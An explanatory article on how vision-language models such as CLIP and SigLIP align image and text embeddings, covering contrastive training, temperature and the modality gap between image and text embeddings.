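# How vision-language models align image and text embeddings, and what happens when an image is pulled toward a text

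## What does it mean for an image and a sentence to have comparable vectors?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network, or a set of them, that handles images and text together. Many VLMs depend on turning each image and each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting description have similar lists. An embedding is also a vector, because its numbers can serve as the coordinates of an arrow drawn from the origin of some space. The network that computes an embedding is called an encoder. A dual encoder has one encoder for images and another for text, and training adjusts both until their outputs are comparable. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021.

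A vision-language model can be used to choose among three captions for a photograph of a dog: "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a diagram". The image encoder converts the photograph into one vector, and the text encoder converts each caption into a vector with the same number of entries. A fixed formula scores the photograph's vector against each caption's vector, and the caption with the highest score is chosen. Neither encoder receives the photograph and a caption together, so the photograph's vector is the same whichever captions it is compared with. The scores therefore depend only on information already in the vectors.

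### Vectors, angles and the unit sphere

The formula in CLIP is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Computing it takes two ingredients. One is the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (Pythagoras's theorem, carried past two dimensions). The other is the dot product of two vectors: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

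cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose the encoders produced only three numbers each, and the dog photograph came out as (2, 1, 2) and the caption "a photo of a dog" as (2, 2, 1). These numbers are invented to keep the sums easy. The dot product is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. The photograph's vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and so does the caption's. The cosine similarity is therefore 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. The other two captions, with invented vectors of their own, do worse:

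| Caption | Vector | Dot product with the photograph | Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance on the unit sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.47 |
| "a photo of a cat" | (2, −2, 1) | 4 | 0.44 | 64° | 1.05 |
| "a diagram" | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 90° | 1.41 |

The cosine in the last column depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Doubling every entry of the photograph's vector, to (4, 2, 4), doubles both the dot product and the vector's length, so the cosine stays at 0.89. It is therefore convenient to divide each vector by its own length, which turns (2, 1, 2) into roughly (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). Every vector then has length 1, and its tip lies on the unit sphere, the sphere of radius 1 around the origin. The cosine of two such vectors is their dot product, and the straight-line distance d between their tips satisfies d² = 2 − 2cos(u,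 v). A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, so "the most similar caption" and "the nearest caption" are the same caption, and people in the field use the two phrases interchangeably.

Real embeddings are much longer than three numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP, describe versions whose embeddings have between 512 and 1,024 numbers. Training sets all of them, so nobody assigns a meaning such as "furriness" to any one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for CLIP, consists of 150,528 numbers, so an encoder that reduces these to 512 has to discard most of the detail. Very many different images must therefore share almost the same embedding.

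The toy example is unrealistic in another way too. Matching images and captions in CLIP score well below 0.89, because image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap). The outcome depends on how far one caption's cosine exceeds the others, and that lead can be tiny. An example in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository compares an image of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and prints 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. To get these figures, the program multiplies each cosine by 100 and applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The figures imply that the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog", on a scale from −1 to 1.

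The percentages therefore show how a caption compares with the others on the list, and are a poor guide to how well it fits the picture. If all three captions were wrong, one would still come first, possibly with a high percentage.

### Labelling and searching

Choosing among captions becomes a general way to classify images when each caption names a category. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, describes the procedure. Someone writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", the text encoder converts the resulting sentences into embeddings, and each new image receives the class whose embedding is most similar to its own. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. Adding a category requires only another sentence, whereas a conventional classifier has a fixed set of outputs and must be retrained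 on pictures of the new category.

The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The original ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, achieved about the same accuracy after training on them. This result is the main reason CLIP attracted so much attention. But OpenAI reported in its *CLIP* announcement that the model was barely better than guessing when counting objects or estimating how close the nearest car in a photo was. It classified 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the class names, which sometimes took trial and error to get right.

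The choice of categories can matter more than the phrasing. OpenAI had the model classify portraits using a list of race labels and a few offensive ones, such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under in an offensive category. When the testers added the label "child", the share fell to about 8.7%. The embeddings of the images and the original labels were the same in both runs, but many of those portraits were now closer to "child" than to any of the original labels.

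Classification compares one image with several texts to find the nearest text. Text-to-image search reverses the roles, comparing one text query with many images to find the nearest image. Images can also be compared with each other, since all the vectors share one space.

Because the two encoders are separate, the owner of a photo library can compute all the image embeddings once and store them. A new query then requires one pass through the text encoder and one dot product per stored image. For very large collections, some database methods find approximate nearest neighbours without checking every entry. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) compared embedding models with large language models that inspected the candidate images directly, using sets of photographs chosen to be hard to tell apart. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were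 statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. With the image vectors computed beforehand, the embedding models ranked 1,000 queries in under two seconds, while the language models took more than three hours. Newer language models may well be more accurate than these two, but they seem unlikely to close a speed difference of more than five thousand to one.

### From word vectors to CLIP

The idea of a shared space for images and words is older than CLIP. OpenAI's announcement traces it to 2013, when Richard Socher and co-authors at Stanford trained a model to place small photographs among word vectors and showed that it could predict two classes absent from its training images. Word vectors were already familiar by then. A program that processes enough text can give each word a vector, called an embedding, so that words that appear in similar contexts lie close together.

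DeViSE, published the same year by Frome and colleagues, scaled this up. They started from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (2013) describes how they replaced its final layer with a linear map into the space of word vectors, and trained that map to place an image closer to the vector of its correct label than to the vectors of other labels. An image of an unfamiliar object could then land near a word for which the system had no pictures. But DeViSE did worse than the ordinary classifier on the original 1,000 categories, according to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

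The 2013 paper just mentioned proposed a simpler method, ConSE, which needs no further training. It averages the word vectors of the classifier's top predictions, weighted by the classifier's confidence in each. If the predictions are "wolf" at 0.7 and "fox" at 0.3, the photograph's embedding is 0.7 times the wolf vector plus 0.3 times the fox vector.

Both systems started with a finished set of vectors for category names and then added images. Later work used whole sentences. The *Survey of Visual-Semantic Embedding Methods for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval* (2021) describes a model by Kiros and colleagues that paired an image network with a recurrent network for text, which is already recognisable as a dual encoder.

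CLIP kept this two-part design. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier system for medical images, ConVIRT, used the same contrastive loss, which rewards a matching image and text for being more similar than mismatched ones. The obvious novelty was the amount of data. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An earlier attempt at zero-shot ImageNet classification, by Ang Li and co-authors in 2016, had used the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photos and reached 11.5%. The larger dataset may not explain the whole rise from 11.5% to 76.2%. OpenAI also reports that in small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive objective was 4 to 10 times as efficient as the caption-writing objective it tried first, and that a newer image architecture, the Vision Transformer, brought a further threefold gain in computing efficiency.

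### Present uses

Dual encoders of this kind are still the standard way to obtain general-purpose image embeddings, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). Most of the changes the paper lists since 2021 are to the loss, the data and the scale.

Dual encoders now compete with other designs in search. Gemini Embedding 2, which Google made public in March 2026, passes text, images, video and audio through one shared network instead of a separate encoder for each. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports that the model outperforms the rivals it was tested against on both text-to-image and image-to-text search. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) presents another family of embedding models for searching across text and images. These models differ internally from CLIP, but users still embed the query and look for the nearest stored vector.

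Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to turn the user's prompt into embeddings that steer the generation of the picture. Other programs use both the text and image encoders to measure how similar a picture is to the prompt, and repeatedly adjust the picture to increase that similarity.

Developers of AI assistants that answer questions about pictures commonly take the image encoder from a dual encoder, leave out the text encoder, and connect the image encoder to a language model. The image encoder then limits the whole system, because the language model has no other access to the picture. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to motivate a study that measured all 210 combinations of 70 image encoders and three small language models. The aim was to predict, with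 little compute, which encoder would work well with a given language model, but the usual tests of an encoder on its own were mediocre predictors. An image classification test, for instance, gave rank correlations of between 0.48 and 0.59 with the finished systems' performance, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Evidently, an embedding space that works well for labelling photographs does not always work as well for a language model.

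### Gradients and perturbations

Two further concepts are necessary for understanding how an image's embedding can move.

The similarity between a photograph and a caption depends on every pixel of the photograph. The gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels is a list of how fast the similarity would change if each pixel value alone changed slightly. Together, these rates give the direction of steepest increase in similarity. Training uses gradients with respect to the encoder's weights instead, and leaves the images unchanged.

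A perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, usually one too small for a person to notice. Camera noise and file compression cause perturbations by accident, and a person or program can also make one deliberately. The definition of cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that a small change to the pixels will move the embedding only a small distance.

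## How does training bring matching images and texts together?

CLIP's encoders begin with random weights, so a dog photograph is initially no closer to "a photo of a dog" than to any other sentence. Each training step takes a batch of image-caption pairs, compares every image with every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs become slightly more similar relative to the mismatched ones. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes batches of 32,768 pairs, each of which gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion incorrect ones. Nobody has to label these pairings, because the images and captions came from the internet already matched. Training went through 400 million pairs 32 times, which takes roughly 390,000 steps.

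### One step with three pairs

A batch of three is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it holds a dog photograph, a cat photograph and a diagram, each with its own caption. A linear map at the end of each encoder gives all six vectors the same number of entries. The program then fills in a table of cosine similarities, here with invented numbers:

| | Dog caption | Cat caption | Diagram caption |
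|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cat photograph | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Diagram | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Next, the program divides every entry by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax function along each row. The dog photograph's row becomes three probabilities, which amount to a guess about which caption belongs to it. Softmax down each column gives the opposite guess, about which image belongs to each caption. The loss is low when both sets of guesses put high probability on the diagonal:

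pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

qᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ)

L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ (log pᵢ + log qᵢ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, so sᵢᵢ is the similarity of a true pair. The temperature is τ (tau), exp(x) means e to the power x, and Σ is a sum over the batch. The probability of the right caption for image i is pᵢ, and the probability of the right image for caption i is qᵢ. The penalty for each is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches 0. L averages these penalties over all pairs and both directions.

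This is the contrastive loss, which many papers call InfoNCE, for "information noise-contrastive estimation". Van den Oord and co-authors popularised the name in 2018. Radford and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Sohn on learning distances between images.

At a temperature of 0.07, the three-pair batch has a loss of about 0.44, while spreading the probability evenly would give log 3, or 1.10. To finish the step, the program computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights of both encoders and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Then it draws another batch.

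This training assumes that no other caption in the batch describes the image, but among tens of thousands of pairs from the web, some will. If a batch contains two photographs of golden retrievers, the loss penalises the model for matching either one with the other's caption, even though that caption fits. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, acknowledge that the assumption is usually imperfect. Training evidently works anyway, presumably because accidental matches are much rarer than true mismatches.

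### What the temperature does

The temperature determines how large a lead the right caption needs. The dog photograph's row shows this most easily:

| Caption | Cosine similarity | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (correct) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.993 |
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Diagram | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

The penalty for this row, −log pᵢ, is 0.55 at the higher temperature and 0.007 at the lower one, even though the embeddings are the same.

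CLIP learns its temperature, τ, along with the weights. The temperature starts at 0.07, and Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, report that it reaches 0.01 during training. It can't go lower because Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100 after finding that training otherwise became unstable. OpenAI's example program uses the same factor of 100 to turn cosines into percentages. Mager and colleagues also find that low temperatures help to produce the modality gap.

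The loss depends on how far the right caption's cosine is above the others in its row, rather than on how high it is. Adding 0.60 to every cosine in the row doesn't change the loss, because the added amount cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. Cosines of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give exactly the same probabilities as 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. A matching pair with a cosine of 0.30 can therefore have a loss near zero. But if the right caption scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores 0.92, the right one gets a probability of only about 0.12 at a temperature of 0.01.

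The task is harder than the example with three captions suggests, because in a full CLIP batch the right caption has 32,767 competitors. At a temperature of 0.01, if they all scored 0.05 below the right caption, it would get less than half a percent of the probability. If they all scored 0.15 below, it would get about 99%. At a temperature of 0.07, the same 99% would require a lead of about 1.05, more than half the range of the cosine. This may well be why the temperature falls until it hits the cap. Once the ranking is mostly right, a smaller τ is an easy way to lower the loss.

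### Attraction and repulsion

The effect of a training step on a single embedding is easier to see from the gradient than from the loss. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, write it in a convenient form. Let xₖ be the embedding of image k and yᵢ the embedding of caption i. To lower the loss, yᵢ should move in the direction

(xᵢ − yᵢ) − Σₖ wₖ (xₖ − yᵢ)

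The weight wₖ is the average of two softmax probabilities, one from the row of image k and one from the column of caption i. It is large when the model is likely to mistake image k and caption i for a pair. (The paper uses squared distances in place of cosines, which on the unit sphere only rescales the temperature.)

The term in front of the sum pulls the caption toward its own image. Each term in the sum pushes the caption away from one image, and the push is strongest for the images that the model scores as most similar to the caption. The sum includes the caption's own image, so part of the pull cancels, leaving a net pull of 1 − wᵢ. For the dog caption in the three-pair batch, at a temperature of 0.07, the net pull toward the dog photograph is 0.39, and the pushes away from the cat photograph and the diagram are 0.25 and 0.11.

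At a temperature of 0.01, the net pull falls to 0.005. The full gradient contains a factor of 1/τ, which offsets part of this drop, but the pull is still about twelve times weaker than before. The dog photograph and its caption have almost stopped approaching each other, although the angle between them is still 73 degrees.

Chowers and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with three points from each modality in a plane. When every point's nearest neighbour in the other modality was its partner, both the loss and the gradient were close to zero, even with a visible gap between the two sets. The loss is lowest when partners sit exactly on top of each other, but many other arrangements do almost as well, and gradient descent can settle in one of them because the gradient there is so small.

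Describing training as forces on individual embeddings is a simplification, because training can't move embeddings one at a time. It changes the weights of an encoder, which uses the same weights for every image. A step that separates the dog caption from the cat photograph will also shift thousands of other embeddings, including those of images outside the batch.

### Alignment and uniformity

Without repulsion, training could trivially succeed by giving every image and every sentence the same vector. All true pairs would then have a cosine of 1, but the vectors couldn't be used to tell anything apart. In a good space, matching items are close together and everything else is spread out. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) defines formulas for these two requirements. It considers a single encoder f,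 whose matching pairs are typically two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops.

Alignment is the closeness of matching pairs. Its loss is the average, over such pairs, of the distance between their embeddings raised to some positive power α:

alignment loss = E[ |f(x) − f(y)|^α ]

Uniformity is how evenly the embeddings cover the unit sphere. Its loss uses pairs of inputs drawn independently, with a positive constant t:

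uniformity loss = log E[ exp(−t × |f(x) − f(y)|²) ]

E stands for an average, and lower is better in both cases. The exponential in the uniformity loss heavily penalizes points that nearly coincide. A simpler formula, such as the average cosine, wouldn't work, because two tight clumps on opposite sides of the sphere would get the best possible score.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of wrong pairings, M, grows without limit, the contrastive loss minus a constant that depends only on M approaches a sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly uniform encoder, if one exists, minimises the second. The difference from this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, which gives some theoretical support for large batches. On a finite dataset, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, because perfect alignment puts all versions of each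 image at a single point, leaving the rest of the sphere empty.

They also checked the idea by training small networks to place photographs on a circle. Contrastive training spread the photographs more evenly than ordinary training on labels did, and kept altered versions of the same photograph close together. In larger experiments on images and text, directly minimising the two formulas produced embeddings at least as useful as those from the contrastive loss.

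CLIP fits this account only in part. A true pair with a cosine of 0.30 is 1.18 apart on the unit sphere, not much closer than two vectors at a right angle (1.41), which is poor alignment by Wang and Isola's measure. Mager and colleagues argue that the cause is the use of two encoders. With one encoder, any change to the weights affects both members of a pair. CLIP's encoders share no weights, and its loss never compares an image with an image or a caption with a caption, so the encoders can make wrong pairs less similar partly by keeping all images away from all texts.

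### SigLIP and SigLIP 2

Softmax makes each probability depend on a whole row or column of the table. Zhai and colleagues proposed SigLIP, a method whose loss does not have this dependence. This loss treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the image and caption belong together.

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ × (t × sᵢⱼ + b))

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), converts any number to a probability. The label zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The factor t multiplies the cosine, as 1/τ does in CLIP, and b is a learned offset called the bias. Training starts with t at 10 and b at −10, so the initial probability of a match is close to 0 for almost every cell, which is correct for all but one cell in N. Without this starting point, the huge number of wrong pairs would dominate the loss, and the first steps would be large corrections in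 the same direction.

The answer changes from "no" to "yes" where the cosine equals −b/t. If t is 100 and b is −27.5, the threshold is 0.275, and the dog photograph's three captions get probabilities of 0.92, 0.08 and 0.0006. With SigLIP, adding 0.60 to all the cosines would push all three probabilities close to 1 until training adjusted b. SigLIP therefore applies one threshold to all images, while CLIP's loss only compares each image's captions with each other. But the threshold can be far below 1, so matching pairs still don't have to be close in absolute terms. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP shows a modality gap too.

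Large batches have to be split across many chips, which is easier with the sigmoid loss. Softmax requires every chip to take account of similarities from all the others, while the sigmoid loss lets each chip work through the table in small blocks and add up the results. On four of Google's TPU v4 chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with SigLIP, but only 2,048 with a comparable CLIP model.

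They used this efficiency to test how much large batches help. With a fixed image encoder, the sigmoid loss did much better than softmax for batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the difference nearly disappeared above that. They tried batches of up to one million pairs, but accuracy had largely levelled off by 32,000. When they trained both encoders, SigLIP did best at 32,000 pairs, while softmax did best at 98,000 but was no more accurate. Larger batches sometimes made results worse. When they increased a multilingual model's batch size from 32,000 to 240,000 pairs, the share of Chinese captions that retrieved the right image first fell from 32.5% to 23.7%. In practice, extra wrong pairings stop helping at batch sizes far from the infinite limit in Wang and Isola's theorem.

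In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept the sigmoid loss and added other training tasks. They attached a text decoder to the image encoder and trained the decoder to write captions, describe marked regions and give a region's coordinates from its description. They discarded the decoder after training. The region tasks force the image encoder to retain information about where things are, which a whole-image caption seldom requires.

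The last 20% of training added two tasks that use images alone. In self-distillation, a student encoder receives a small part of an image and has to reproduce the output of a teacher encoder that received all of it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In masked prediction, half of the image patches are hidden from the student, which has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The training data covered 109 languages, and 90% of the image-text pairs came from English pages.

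Tschannen and colleagues compare the models at the same encoder size and image resolution (in %, and for search, the share of queries that put the right image first):

| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | Text-to-image search, COCO | Text-to-image search, 36 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 33.1 | not reported |
| SigLIP | 76.2 | 47.2 | 22.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2 | 52.1 | 40.3 |

COCO is a standard collection of captioned photographs. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on different data as well as with different losses, so the sigmoid loss can't be credited with the whole difference between them. When Zhai and colleagues trained models with both losses on the same data in large batches, the results were close.

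### Embedding models built on language models

A dual encoder has difficulty with a query that combines a picture and a question about it, because the two are embedded separately and combined only after both encoders have finished. *Gemini Embedding 2* gives this as a reason for using one network for all inputs. Several developers, including Google, Alibaba and Tencent, released such models in 2026. They generally start with a language model that can process images and retrain it to produce a single vector instead of a written answer. The picture and the question then pass through the same layers and can affect each other's processing.

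The network produces one vector per token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), and developers have to reduce these to a single vector. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 lets every token draw on every other, averages the token vectors, and applies a linear map to get 3,072 numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding keeps the one-way attention of a text generator, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. It adds a final token to the input and uses that token's vector, because only that vector can reflect the whole input. According to *Reconstructing Content with Collaborative Attention for Universal Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026), most models of this type do something similar. *MoEMB* (2026) also explores saving computation by passing each token through only a few of the network's many "expert" sub-networks.

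Qwen3-VL-Embedding also accepts an instruction with each input. The default instruction is "Represent the user's input", but a developer can replace it with one that specifies what should count as relevant. The same photograph can therefore have different embeddings for different tasks, whereas CLIP gives it only one.

The contrastive loss has changed less than the architecture. Google and Alibaba both still divide cosine similarities by a temperature, apply softmax and penalise a low probability for the right match. Most of their changes are to the wrong matches. Random captions soon become too easy to reject, so both add "hard negatives", which are wrong answers chosen to resemble the right one. Alibaba finds them by using an existing embedding model to retrieve the closest candidates for each query.

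This makes accidental matches more of a problem, since some of the closest candidates will be correct answers that nobody has marked as correct. Gemini Embedding 2's developers leave out any comparison in which two examples have the same query or the same answer. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* describes a broader rule, under which training ignores a supposed wrong match if its cosine similarity exceeds that of the true match by more than 0.1. The paper also uses different losses for different data. In classification, for example, the loss treats only labels known to be wrong as wrong matches.

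Both developers apply the loss to shortened versions of each embedding as well as the full one. For Gemini Embedding 2, the shortened versions are the first 768 and the first 1,536 numbers. Training on them encourages the network to put the most useful information first, so users can save storage by dropping the later numbers. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller open model from Google with the same option, and reports that the model outperforms others two to twelve times its size.

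Alibaba's last training stage uses a second model, a reranker, which takes a query and a candidate together and estimates the probability that they match. The reranker is too slow to search a large collection, but its graded scores contain more information than a "right" or "wrong" label. The embedding model learns to reproduce these probabilities using only the cosines between embeddings. In the 2-billion-parameter version, this raised the image retrieval score from 72.4 to 78.8 but lowered image classification from 71.2 to 61.8. Merging the weights from before and after the stage gave 74.8 for retrieval and 70.3 for classification. Tencent's *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) describes a similar sequence of large-scale alignment followed by refinement with finer relevance judgements.

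It is hard to tell how much these refinements contribute, because each developer changes the data, starting model and loss together. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) tries to separate their effects by holding the model, data and training budget fixed. Before comparing new methods, it tuned four routine settings of a model with the standard contrastive loss, including the learning rate and the method for reducing token vectors to one. The tuned model scored 65.1 on a collection of 36 image tasks. Alibaba's paper lists 59.7 for an earlier model of the same size and training method, on what appears to be the same collection. If the two figures are comparable, more than five points came from tuning, without changing the loss.

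## Why do images and texts still occupy separate regions, and does it matter?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described the modality gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in models trained on ordinary photographs, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences, so it isn't specific to CLIP. The gap is surprising because the contrastive loss is lowest when every image's embedding coincides with its caption's.

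### The gap vector

The usual measure of the gap is the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. This difference, g, is the gap vector:

g = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the embeddings of image i and its caption, each scaled to length 1. Liang and colleagues found a gap vector of length 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO.

Multiplying out the square of that length shows what it measures:

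|g|² = (average image–image cosine) + (average text–text cosine) − 2 × (average image–text cosine)

Averaged over all pairs, matching or not, the cosine between two items of the same kind is about 0.34 (half of 0.82²) higher than the cosine between an image and a text. In OpenAI's example with the diagram, the winning text led by only 0.055. In a search over a mixed collection, a photograph used as the query will therefore tend to retrieve other photographs before its own caption. Ordinary zero-shot classification avoids this problem because all the candidates are texts.

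The gap vector g accounts for only part of the distance between an image and its caption. If matching pairs have an average cosine of about 0.3, their average squared distance is about 1.4, and the shared offset g contributes 0.67 of that 1.4. The rest differs from pair to pair, so moving all the texts along g would still leave a typical caption about 0.85 away from its image.

The offset is also concentrated in a few of the embedding's entries. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that most entries have nearly the same average for images and texts, but a few have very different averages. Two entries were enough to tell every image from every text in their COCO test. When they set the entries with the largest differences to zero, the gap closed, but retrieval accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered as they zeroed more.

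### Narrow cones at the start of training

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists five kinds of explanation for the gap and notes that most of the supporting work used numerical examples with few data pairs. In the oldest explanation, from Liang and colleagues, the gap starts before training.

A neural network's embeddings fill only a narrow cone of the sphere. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks and compared all pairs within each network. The average cosines were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, and even the least similar pairs had positive cosines. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space, by comparison, are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to 0. The cone is even narrower with random weights: an untrained ResNet gave an average cosine of 0.99. The cone also remained when the inputs were random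 noise instead of photographs.

The cause appears to be the non-linear step between a network's layers. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide layer with random weights, followed by ReLU, very probably increases the cosine between two vectors unless they already point in almost the same direction. Similarity therefore builds up with depth. In their tests, networks without a non-linear step showed little of this effect.

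The direction of the cone depends on the random starting weights. Initialising the same network 25 times and giving it the same data produced 25 distinct cones. CLIP's two encoders therefore start with a gap between their embeddings before any training.

To find out why training doesn't close the gap between image and text embeddings, Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings in the finished CLIP model toward each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. Fine-tuning at temperatures of 0.1 and 1 also shrank or closed the gap. In a simulation with six pairs on a sphere, closing the gap raised the loss only when two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own.

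They also trained two models from scratch on COCO to separate the effect of the starting position from that of the loss. The first started normally, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The starting cones therefore explain a good part of the final gap, but the loss can create more than half of it even when the initial gap is close to zero.

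### How a starting gap can survive

Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an initial gap will persist. Their first theorem assumes that each modality forms a tight cluster and that the distance between the clusters is much larger than their width. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, with 5,000 images and texts, the embeddings fitted both assumptions well.

From this start, the gradient flattens each cluster in the direction of the gap. For each image, the softmax assigns the captions probabilities that sum to 1. A caption slightly nearer to the images than its neighbours receives more than an average share of the probability across all images, so the loss pushes it away. A caption slightly farther away receives less, so the loss pulls it closer. Both clusters end up as thin sheets facing each other, with all the images at one coordinate along the gap and all the captions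 at another.

The second theorem assumes that such a direction exists, with one fixed coordinate for all images and another for all texts. It also assumes that, for the rest of training, each caption receives a total probability of exactly 1 from all the images, and each image receives the same total from all the captions. The attraction and repulsion along the gap then cancel exactly, so training never changes the distance between the sheets. In all other directions, training brings each image and its caption together. The gap vector therefore ends up the same for every pair and orthogonal (at a right angle) to the differences within each modality.

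The assumption about total probabilities is the more demanding one. In the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, it fails at the beginning of training but holds approximately late in training. The simulations also move each embedding freely, which real training can't do.

As the theorem predicts, the gap vector is nearly orthogonal to the differences within each modality in the models that Chowers and colleagues checked. But the vector isn't the same for every pair, as the leftover distance in CLIP shows. The theorem also predicts that classes have matching neighbours among image embeddings and among text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours in both sets, and in most of their tests the two rankings disagreed about as much as unrelated rankings would.

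Zhang and colleagues earlier proposed that the gap comes from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary along only a few directions. Chowers and colleagues give counterexamples in which clusters that vary equally in all directions end with a gap, and two perfectly flat sets end fully aligned.

### Two encoders with the same start

If the gap came only from starting positions, removing the initial separation should remove it. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tested this in a deliberately easy setting. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, shifted its initial embeddings to overlap with those of the first, and used two copies of the same photograph as each matching pair. They trained on only 2,048 photographs, until the loss reached zero.

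A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder had produced an embedding rose from chance at the start of training to 100% at the end. Fahim and colleagues conclude that the two-encoder loss itself creates the gap, and propose renaming it the "contrastive gap".

Their result shows that a separation can arise with no difference in modality, no mismatched pairs and no initial gap. But the squared distance between the two averages rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, compared with about 0.67 in CLIP. In 512 dimensions, a slight but consistent offset is enough to make two groups perfectly separable, so perfect separability doesn't imply a large gap. Other causes could therefore account for most of CLIP's gap.

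Mager and colleagues ran a stricter version with handwritten digits. Both encoders had the same architecture and started with identical weights, so they initially gave the same embedding for the same input. Each matching pair was two views of one digit, altered by random rotation, cropping and noise. The researchers trained models at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1.

At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders separated almost immediately and ended 0.75 apart. The distance fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed near that value at higher temperatures. Over the same range, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder produced an embedding fell from 100% to about 50%, which is chance.

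This is strong evidence that the loss can create a gap, since the theorems of Chowers and colleagues don't apply to encoders that start together. The two papers are compatible, because the theorems show that an initial gap is enough to leave a final one under certain conditions, while the digit experiment shows that an initial gap isn't necessary. But the loss only preserves the gap in Chowers and colleagues' account, whereas it produces the gap in the digit experiment. CLIP's image and text embeddings start apart and its temperature is low, so both accounts could explain part of its gap.

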